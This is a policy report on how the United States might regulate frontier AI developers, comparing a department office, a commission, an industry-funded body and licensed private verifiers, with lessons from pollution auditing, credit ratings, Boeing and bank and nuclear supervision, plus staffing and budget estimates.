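A national regulator has more leverage over a foreign company that wants customers in its country. The EU generally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. It relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. An American regulator could fine a foreign company with American revenue or assets, but it would have no practical way to collect a fine from a company that has neither and only publishes its model's parameters online.

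The regulator could also put duties on the domestic businesses that run these models for others. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have covered providers of computing power as well as developers, while California's and New York's later laws cover only developers. Cloud companies could check the accounts of heavy users or add filters to the models they host. These measures would apply to most ordinary businesses that use the models, but not to a criminal gang that runs them on its own chips.

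Regulators can still use the delay before open-weight models catch up. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat AISI's Zero Energy network, came out in September 2026. If the gap in hacking skills stays at six or seven months, people could be downloading a model with similar abilities by March or April 2027. A regulator that had tested the American model promptly could have warned hospitals and power companies what to expect and pressed them to install updates before then. The regulator could also test each major open-weight model on the day of its release, without needing anyone's permission.

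Rules for American developers are therefore more effective against some risks than others. A delay of a few months is long enough to fix many software flaws but much too short to develop and distribute vaccines against a new virus. For biological weapons, domestic safeguards would mostly postpone the danger unless the countries where open-weight developers are based adopted similar rules.

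## Choosing the kind of body and keeping it independent

Under any of these thresholds, the regulator would oversee only a handful of companies, some of them among the richest in the world. It would depend on them for information, recruit from the same small pool of experts and perhaps be funded by their fees. Regulators in that position can drift towards serving the industry they oversee, a problem called regulatory capture. A President who can dismiss the head of the regulator can also press that person to approve one company's model or delay another's.

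Most of the bills in Congress would give the job of regulating developers to an office in a government department. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a commission of about five members. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint would also use independent verifiers, which are private organisations that the government licenses or accredits to check developers.

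| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the standards | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office in a department (FRONTIER Act) | Commerce Secretary | Mostly taxpayers | The office, by regulation | The Secretary, the President and the courts |
| Commission (Sunstein) | President and Senate, if it follows other commissions | Taxpayers or AI companies | The commission, by regulation | The courts and, in practice, the President |
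| Industry-funded body (FINRA today) | Its members and board, with public governors in the majority | Member firms | The body, with the SEC's approval | The SEC and the courts |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Each developer picks one from those with a licence | The developer that hires it | Each verifier proposes its methods and the office approves them | The office, which can revoke the licence |

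### An office in a department

Three bills would each rely on a different federal department. The FRONTIER Act would use the Department of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would use the Department of Homeland Security. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put mandatory testing in the Department of Energy, which would also have to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight, according to Biometric Update.

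A department can start quickly because it already has lawyers, offices and, in Commerce's case, CAISI's testers. But it also has other aims, and Commerce exists largely to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

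Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security without the Senate vote that under secretaries normally need. The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the July text creates this post only in its definitions, and no section sets up an office, gives it staff or authorises a general budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises this gap. The June draft would at least have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

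The Secretary could also overrule the Under Secretary on the most important decisions. Only the Secretary could issue an emergency order, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for issuing an order but not for deciding against one, so the public might never learn that the government's own expert had wanted to stop a model. On the other hand, these orders would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out informal restrictions like those of June 2026.

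OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also relies on Commerce. It would make CAISI evaluate frontier models before release and have outside auditors check developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If, for example, CAISI could finish 12 evaluations a year and companies released 20 models, eight would go out without a completed evaluation, and a company in a hurry would benefit from CAISI being short of staff.

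In July 2025, Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, and that it be illegal for them to lie about whether they followed those frameworks. It did not call for a new agency or compulsory government testing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each since published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI.

### A commission

The body Sunstein describes is closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He argues that several members deliberate better than a single head and bring in more points of view. The commission could investigate, demand reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders, and the courts could review most of what it did. It might have to report on the risks within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license AI models and whether AI companies should fund it.

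Sunstein would like an AI commission to be independent of the President, but the Constitution is an obstacle. In 1935, the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop a President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause, and later independent agencies relied on that ruling. Sunstein writes that the Court has recently rejected that principle, except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could now create an independent AI commission. The President could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but no court would enforce that promise.

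Even without protection from dismissal, a commission has some advantages over a single official. Members who disagree can publish dissents, and a President who wants a different decision may have to replace three people instead of one. But dismissals can also leave a commission with too few members to act. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members of the five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it unable to take most official actions. A commission that might have to halt a model within hours would need a rule that lets the remaining members, or a named official, act in an emergency.

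### A body paid for by the industry

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that was based on FINRA and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Clayton's task force may still let the industry set up such a body.

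A body like FINRA can pay market salaries and hire people who understand the product, but an AI version would depend on far fewer firms. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so most of them could each leave without much effect on its budget. If six frontier developers split the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its income. During the voluntary stage, any of them could threaten to withdraw both its money and its models.

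The government would still have to hire experts under this design. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can reverse its penalties. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body cannot exercise that kind of government power alone. A private body with the power to keep an AI model off the market would probably need similar supervision. The officials reviewing its decisions would have to understand the tests, or they would tend to approve whatever it decided.

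### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The idea of licensed verifiers draws heavily on regulatory markets, one of the three kinds of legal infrastructure that Hadfield (2026) discusses in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private organisations to work out how to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these organisations, and competition among them is supposed to produce better methods than a government office would develop alone.

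The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create such a market for very large developers. It would work like this:

1. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, the Under Secretary writes the licensing rules, including rules on conflicts of interest and on how verifiers disclose their funding.
2. An organisation applies with a plan that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, how it would get a developer to correct problems and how its methods would keep up with the technology.
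3. The Under Secretary grants a licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.
4. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier of its choice. It has a year from the first licence that goes to a verifier with room for a client, or 90 days from when the developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later.
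5. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the report before the government sees it.
6. The Under Secretary revokes the licence if the verifier misled the government, departed from its plan in a serious way, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

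The last rule gives verifiers a good reason to report bad news. The threat of being struck off would be less credible if there were only two or three verifiers, because removing one could leave developers with nobody to hire. Auditing has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving four large accounting firms.

The timetable is slow. If Congress passed the bill in its next session and it became law on 1 July 2027, the rules could take until late December. If the first licence took another six months, developers would have until mid-2029 to hire a verifier. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin, and the Act provides no substitute. The Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they seemed.

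Payment is the weakest part of the Act's safeguards for independence. An organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a verifier's licence, but would then depend on that industry for its income. For the simpler compliance audits of large developers, the Act forbids the auditor and developer to have a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. For verifiers, it leaves such matters to the Under Secretary's rules. It doesn't limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one client, require developers to change verifiers after some years, or stop them from dropping one they find too strict.

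The verifier would also decide whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which under the Act means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement is partly technical, but it also depends on how much danger the public should accept, and voters have no say over a private company.

The U.S. House of Representatives text makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim must prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion of equipment could not sue even a verifier that had lied. Some protection may be necessary, since few organisations would risk bankruptcy for an auditing fee, but Congress could cap damages for negligence instead of abolishing them.

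### ARI's three phases

ARI believes that no healthy market for verifiers exists and that one may never emerge. It says the government could eventually delegate the technical question of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but should never delegate the policy question of whether that framework meets federal standards. The FRONTIER Act assigns both questions to the verifier.

Compliance checks could move to verifiers in three phases, separately for each area of risk. In the first, government examiners do everything. In the second, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer each examine the company. In the third, two verifiers examine it, and the government assigns one of them. The move from one phase to the next happens only after a named official certifies that there are enough capable verifiers in that area. With six developers and ARI's five areas of risk, there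 would be 30 combinations to examine in each cycle:

| Phase | Examinations by government | By a verifier the developer chose | By a verifier the government assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Three | A share in every area | 30 | 30 |

The government always does some of the work itself, so that its examiners stay skilled enough to repeat a verifier's tests. A large difference between two examinations of the same developer triggers a review, and a verifier that acted in bad faith can lose its accreditation.

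Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. ARI also wants to cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. The cap would be hard to set with so few developers. If three verifiers each worked for two of six developers paying equal fees, each developer would provide half of its verifier's income. If each verifier specialised in certain risks and worked for all six developers, that share would fall to a sixth. ARI's plan to accredit verifiers by area of risk would make the second arrangement easier.

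Verifiers could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but would lose it as the public came to rely on them. ARI objects to the immunity in the FRONTIER Act, arguing that nothing could be worse for safety than a thriving market of verifiers who are not liable for their own negligence.

### Evidence from pollution auditors

The best experiment on paying auditors comes from Gujarat, India, which required certain factories to hire a certified private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial with 473 factories. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the regulator randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent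 engineers repeated a sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories continued as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

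This is strong evidence that honest auditing depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, since all the auditors had the same certification. But the regulator introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The American proposals contain different parts of that package:

| Change in Gujarat | FRONTIER Act (July text) | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator assigns the auditor | No, the developer chooses | In phase three, for one of two verifiers |
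| Fees come from a central fund | Not required | Yes |
| Someone repeats a sample of the work | Only if the Under Secretary orders it | Yes, the government keeps a share in every area |
| Auditors earn more for accuracy | No | No, but bad faith can cost a verifier its accreditation |

Congress could add the first three to the FRONTIER Act fairly easily. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder because many AI risks, especially loss of control, have no agreed measurement to check their findings against. With chimney emissions, an engineer can check the auditor's number by putting a second instrument in the same chimney. For AI, a bonus would work best for narrow facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it claimed to have run.

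### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. For corporate bonds, Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and finds that Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged the companies. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

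The consequences became serious when banks started selling complicated mortgage-backed securities. A bank could ask several rating agencies for an opinion and hire the one whose opinion was most favourable. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. Bad models and a housing bubble contributed to the downgrades, along with the conflict of interest.

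In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to these securities, much as the regulator assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only asked the SEC to study the idea and act on it if appropriate, and the SEC never adopted it. If a frontier AI law left the assignment of verifiers for later, it could easily never be adopted either.

Boeing shows what can happen when a company's own employees check its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint some of their employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

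The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down on the basis of one faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to a 2020 House committee investigation, some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the FAA found no record that anyone had told it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

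Delegation was not the only cause. Boeing also withheld information that government engineers would have needed, and airline safety had improved for decades under the same kind of system. Frontier developers have no comparable safety record. The arrangement most like Boeing's is the White House accord, which relies first on each company's own staff. Licensed verifiers would at least work for someone other than the developer. But the FAA's experience supports ARI's insistence that the government keep doing some examinations itself, because an agency that delegates nearly everything may no longer know what to ask.

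### Separating standards, equipment and testing

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body based on FINRA could work but leave five questions open, including independence. Public governors outnumber industry ones at FINRA, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

National security would be a bigger problem for an AI body than it is for FINRA. An AI body would soon discover capabilities that an enemy could use as a weapon, which has never happened when FINRA examined a broker. Its early access to every company's models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would become an arm of the intelligence agencies if they controlled it too closely, but without their involvement it might miss capabilities that another country then found.

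The body would also need legitimacy at home and abroad. Foreign governments might not accept the verdict of an organisation that American companies fund, and people at home worry about jobs and privacy as well as viruses. It would need enough skilled people and guaranteed access to models, whereas companies now grant access one release at a time. The science of measurement is also immature. Test results often lack an estimate of uncertainty, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes.

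To protect independence, Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among organisations with different sources of money:

| Task | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards body | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Building shared testing equipment and software | An engineering group such as MLCommons, which runs common tests of AI systems | AI companies |
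| Testing the models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Not settled, but separate from the other two |

A company could then pay for better testing software without buying influence over what counts as a pass. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access, including to unreleased models, so they could not quietly withdraw either. In a Lawfare podcast, Nguyen argued that evaluation needs more voices from outside both the companies and the government.

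The plan deals well with the most obvious conflict of interest, but money from outside the industry is harder to find than it seems. RAND, for example, has received large grants for AI work from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Government money would avoid such links, though it would give politicians more influence. Three organisations can also blame each other when something goes wrong, so one public official would still have to decide whether a developer had met the standard.

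Other parts of the plan take little effort and are worth adopting under any design. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on how to handle classified findings. Ratings would be public, the company would receive a confidential report, and officials would receive the secret details. The body would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. It would certify a company's processes and continuing checks rather than a single model at one point in time, and say openly that early results deserve only provisional confidence.

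### Whether federal law should displace state law

If the federal regulator turned out to be weak or captured, the states would be the obvious backstop, but Congress could remove that backstop by preempting state laws. The case for preemption is that a developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so one product could face 50 sets of state paperwork, and the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the others.

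State laws have diverged less than this argument assumes. According to CSIS, the most ambitious state bills have failed, and those that became law mostly mirror what companies were already doing. This also weakens the case against preemption a little, because the states have not yet given the public much stronger protection than the companies' own policies. But the states did act before Congress, and preemption would prevent them from doing so again if new risks appeared.

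The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. This was Bullock's main objection to the draft. The July text covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

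The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would displace existing state laws. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these three areas. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes this as a bar on passing new laws. But *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsor's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. A court might have to decide whether "new" means passed after the federal Act or additional to federal duties.

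The preemption also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because it protects developers of AI models of any size. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and a state could not make it publish a safety framework or report an incident either. However, an outright ban on a type of model does not seem to fall within any of the three preempted subjects. California might therefore be free to impose its proposed moratorium on self-improving AI but not to require a report about it, which is probably not what anyone intended.

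Under ARI's proposal, complying with a federal rule would also satisfy a state rule, but only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, one federal report would satisfy both New York's 72-hour rule and California's 15-day rule, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. Companies would avoid most duplicate paperwork, though they would have to argue over which rules were equivalent. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would also allow stricter state laws.

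States could also help enforce the federal law. Under the July text, a state attorney general who opts in would receive reports about developers and could sue those that broke the rules. This would partly protect against a timid federal regulator, but the US Attorney General could pause a state's case by suing the same company for the same violations. The state could resume its case only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement, once approved by a court, could therefore end a stronger state case.

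## Hiring the experts and funding the regulator

Whichever kind of body Congress chose, Nguyen and colleagues expect its scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. A regulator needs enough experts to notice when a company's account is wrong, though not as many as the developers have.

### The skills and what depends on them

ARI would have testing teams try out the models and a separate team examine how each company works. Tests can reveal that a model passed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing about it. An examination can reveal that the developer never ran its own tests. The two jobs need six kinds of expertise:

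| Skill | What the regulator would get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | Whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a clumsy test |
| Evaluation design | How much a test result reveals about danger outside the test |
| Cybersecurity | Whether an attack on a simulated network would work on a defended one, and whether the regulator's own files are safe |
| Biology | Which laboratory tasks matter, and whether a model's advice would work |
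| Law | Whether an order would survive a challenge in court |
| Examination of companies | Whether staff follow the safety framework when a release is late |

Even existing tests need good engineers to run them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that a model's score depends on the tools and instructions it is given, so testers have to experiment to find its best performance. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether a flawed question caused it to fail. Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking problems. A model might solve 20% with basic tools and 60% with better ones, and testers who couldn't build the better tools would wrongly conclude that the rule didn't apply.

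Rule-writers also need technical help with tasks such as deciding which systems count as high-risk and what developers should disclose, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in AI governance.

Training examiners may be easier than finding people who are already qualified. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had about 40 recruits in training programmes for examiners and risk specialists in 2014. An AI regulator could hire people who have examined banks or nuclear plants and teach them how frontier developers work.

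### Pay and budgets today

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. It pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical allowance", which nearly doubles the pay of its most senior researchers. Its 2026 job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* lists a salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the top level.

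CAISI is much smaller. IFP puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 financial years. IFP estimates that each technical post costs $350,000, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and no computing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while cutting NIST's total laboratory funding by 14%.

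In autumn 2026, the administration renamed CAISI as CAISSI, with "SI" standing for super intelligence. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists six teams, including cyber and chemical and biological testing, none of which was hiring. CAISSI employs only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but its *Careers* page also lists no technical research vacancies.

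The European Commission has said that its AI Office employs more than 125 people, including technologists, lawyers and policy staff. It has hired many of its technology specialists on temporary contracts.

| Employer | Technical pay |
|---|---|
| AISI | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000, including the allowance |
| CAISI | Up to $195,200 on the standard federal scale in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Roughly €50,000 to €70,000 to start on a temporary contract, before allowances |
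| OpenAI | About $1.5 million per employee in shares alone in 2025, on average, according to figures it gave investors |

A few very large pay packages probably raise OpenAI's average, but ordinary research engineers also earn far more than officials. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that government can compete by offering the chance to serve the public and real power to make decisions. AISI also offers early access to models and the freedom to publish. A regulator's staff would be less free to publish, because much of what they learned would be confidential.

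### Ways round the pay gap

Governments have several ways to hire people whom they can't afford on normal terms, and each brings its own conflict of interest:

| Route | How it helps | Conflict of interest | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay authority | The agency can pay specialists above the normal scale | Recruits may own shares in a developer or favour former colleagues | Make them sell the shares and keep them off their former employer's cases for at least a year |
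| National-laboratory status | A contractor employs the staff and sets their pay | The laboratory may also work with AI companies | Bar it from paid work for companies it tests |
| Secondments | A university or another agency lends an expert | The expert will return to an employer that may take developers' money | Refuse secondees from developers and disclose the employer's funding |
| Fixed terms | People can serve for a few years without leaving their field for good | Staff may go easy on a possible next employer | Impose a cooling-off period and make staff report job talks |
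| Contractors | The agency can buy a rare skill for a few weeks | The same firm may advise developers | Make it disclose its clients, and leave final judgements to officials |

IFP would use NIST's authority to create senior scientific posts, but pay for those posts was capped at $225,700 in 2025, which limits how much they would help with hiring. Congress lets the main federal bank regulators set their own pay scales and could do the same for an AI regulator. ARI suggests national-laboratory status as one option. This could allow higher pay because private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories.

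CAISI could borrow university researchers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. IFP considers borrowing staff a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for its smallest version of CAISI. Borrowed experts also take their knowledge with them when they leave.

### The revolving door

Regulators often get their expertise by hiring from industry. AISI's leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such ties matter less at a testing institute than at a regulator that can fine their former employers.

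People leaving for industry cause a different problem, because an examiner who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Staff can also come to see things as the company does after years of daily contact. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on lessons from banking and nuclear power, calls this cultural capture. Making staff wait through a cooling-off period before they join a developer does little to prevent it, so bank regulators also move examiners between companies. The New York Fed limits examiners to five years with one company, and the heads of its teams for the largest firms have stayed about 2.3 years on average.

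US law already bars a bank examiner who had a leading role at a bank from working for it for one year after leaving the government. A longer or wider ban would protect the regulator better but make it harder to recruit. Suppose an examiner could earn $800,000 at a frontier developer or $300,000 elsewhere. A two-year ban on joining any developer would cost that person

2 × ($800,000 − $300,000) = $1 million

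Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. The government could keep paying people their government salary during the ban, which would cost $390,400 for someone at the top of the standard federal scale. Or it could ban them only from working for the companies they had examined. With six developers and regular rotation, though, an examiner who stayed for seven years might still be banned from half of the industry.

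These rules work only if someone checks where people go. The Government Accountability Office's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve had policies on the revolving door but did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply them. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording each employee's previous and next employer from the day it opens, and by requiring departing staff to report new jobs until their ban ends.

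### How bank and nuclear regulators do it

In 2014, the New York Fed supervised 12 of the largest and most complex financial companies in the United States. It had the equivalent of 137 full-time staff in teams devoted to single companies and another 104 who specialised in particular risks at those companies, or about 20 people per company. The single-company teams ranged from 8 to 21 people, not counting the risk specialists.

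The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) describes a similar structure today, with a dedicated team for each company and five programmes that work across all of them. Other agencies examine the same banks. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, puts the total number of examiners at the very largest banks in the hundreds, but it calls its evidence anecdotal. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had 3,138 employees, about two-thirds of them examiners, and a budget of $1.387 billion (OCC, 2026).

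These numbers do not guarantee good supervision. The Fed's own review found that its supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banking assets grew by 37% (Insurance Journal, *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure*, 2023). Silicon Valley Bank, which the Fed supervised, collapsed in March 2023. Signature Bank failed days later, and its main federal regulator admitted that "resource challenges" had left its examination team understaffed (Bloomberg Law, *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses*). Even so, the Fed planned to cut its Washington supervision division from nearly 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%*, 2025). Frontier developers are growing much faster than banks did, so a regulator with a fixed staff would fall behind sooner.

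The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site, each for no more than seven years. It sends in specialists from elsewhere for particular inspections. Federal law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. Each operating reactor pays an annual fee of roughly $5 million, and companies pay a little over $300 an hour for the NRC's work on their inspections and applications.

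Fees like these would suit AI fairly well. An annual charge could pay for the standing staff, and an hourly charge could cover reviews of particular models, so companies that release more models would pay more. Because the fees would be compulsory, companies could not threaten to withdraw their money, though industry funding would still create some conflicts of interest. But the NRC still needs Congress to approve its spending each year, so fees alone would not protect an AI regulator from budget cuts.

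### A budget for six developers

The estimate below covers six developers and ARI's five areas of risk. In the low case, each developer has 8 examiners, as many as the New York Fed's smallest team. In the high case, each has 20, close to the average team there when risk specialists are included. Each area of risk has 6 testers in the low case and 16 in the high case. Another 12 engineers, lawyers and incident investigators serve all the teams in the low case, and 40 in the high case. Based on IFP's ratios, there is one support worker for every ten technical staff in the low case and one for every six in the high case.

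IFP multiplies salaries by about 1.8 to cover benefits and other overheads, so an employee paid $195,200 costs about $350,000, and one paid $300,000 costs $540,000. For simplicity, the estimate applies these figures to everyone, which overstates the cost of support staff.

In the low case, the computing budget assumes that testers examine 12 models a year and run each one 200 times in each area of risk, and that the regulator rents 64 chips all year, mainly to test open-weight models. The high case assumes 24 models, 1,000 runs and 512 chips. In both cases, a run costs $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, and each chip costs $2.50 an hour.

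| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 6 × 8 = 48 | 6 × 20 = 120 |
| Testers | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 16 = 80 |
| Shared specialists | 12 | 40 |
| Support staff | 9 | 40 |
| Total staff | 99 | 280 |
| Staff costs | $34.7 million | $151.2 million |
| Running the tests | $2.0 million | $20.2 million |
| Renting chips | $1.4 million | $11.2 million |
| Outside contracts (10% or 20% of staff costs) | $3.5 million | $30.2 million |
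| **Annual budget** | **$42 million** | **$213 million** |

The low case is nearly three times CAISI's 2026 funding, but it is still a tight budget. Twelve models and five areas of risk mean 60 assessments a year. If each assessment needs three testers, every tester has to work on six a year, which leaves two months per assessment and no time to build new tests like Zero Energy. The $3.5 million for outside contracts also would not go far if the regulator wanted large laboratory trials in biology.

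IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the work the administration has assigned to it, which doesn't include examining companies. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the government budget.

Headcount affects the total cost more than pay does. Giving all 99 people in the low case the higher salary would add about $19 million, so a regulator with limited money would probably do better to pay a small staff well than to hire many people it couldn't keep.

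Even the regulator's high-case budget is small compared with what developers spend. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Six companies at that minimum would spend $20 billion a year in total, and the regulator would cost 0.2% to 1.1% of that. Meta had about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, which is enough to cover the high-case budget every 26 hours or so. If the six companies split the cost equally, each would pay $7 million to $35 million a year, compared with an annual fee of roughly $5 million for a nuclear reactor.

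### Signs that a regulator lacks skill

The clearest sign that a regulator lacks skilled staff is that its findings rest mostly on summaries the companies wrote. Every regulator relies partly on such summaries, because no team of 20 can read everything a large company produces. But a skilled team traces some of the claims back to the original test records. If a regulator's reports never mention a record beyond those the company selected, its team probably isn't doing this.

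Another bad sign is that its staff cannot reproduce a developer's tests. They don't need to repeat them all. If a tenth of a company's results were wrong, repeating 20 chosen at random would have a good chance of exposing at least one:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A regulator that couldn't manage 20 would have to accept the rest on trust and would be unable to check the work of independent verifiers.

Repeated requests for more evidence can also be a sign that a regulator lacks expertise, since people who doubt their own judgement tend to ask for another report. But experienced examiners can be slow too, if their managers want them to be. From 2018 to 2021, the Fed expected its bank supervisors to gather more evidence before considering action, and staff later described pressure to reduce burdens on banks.

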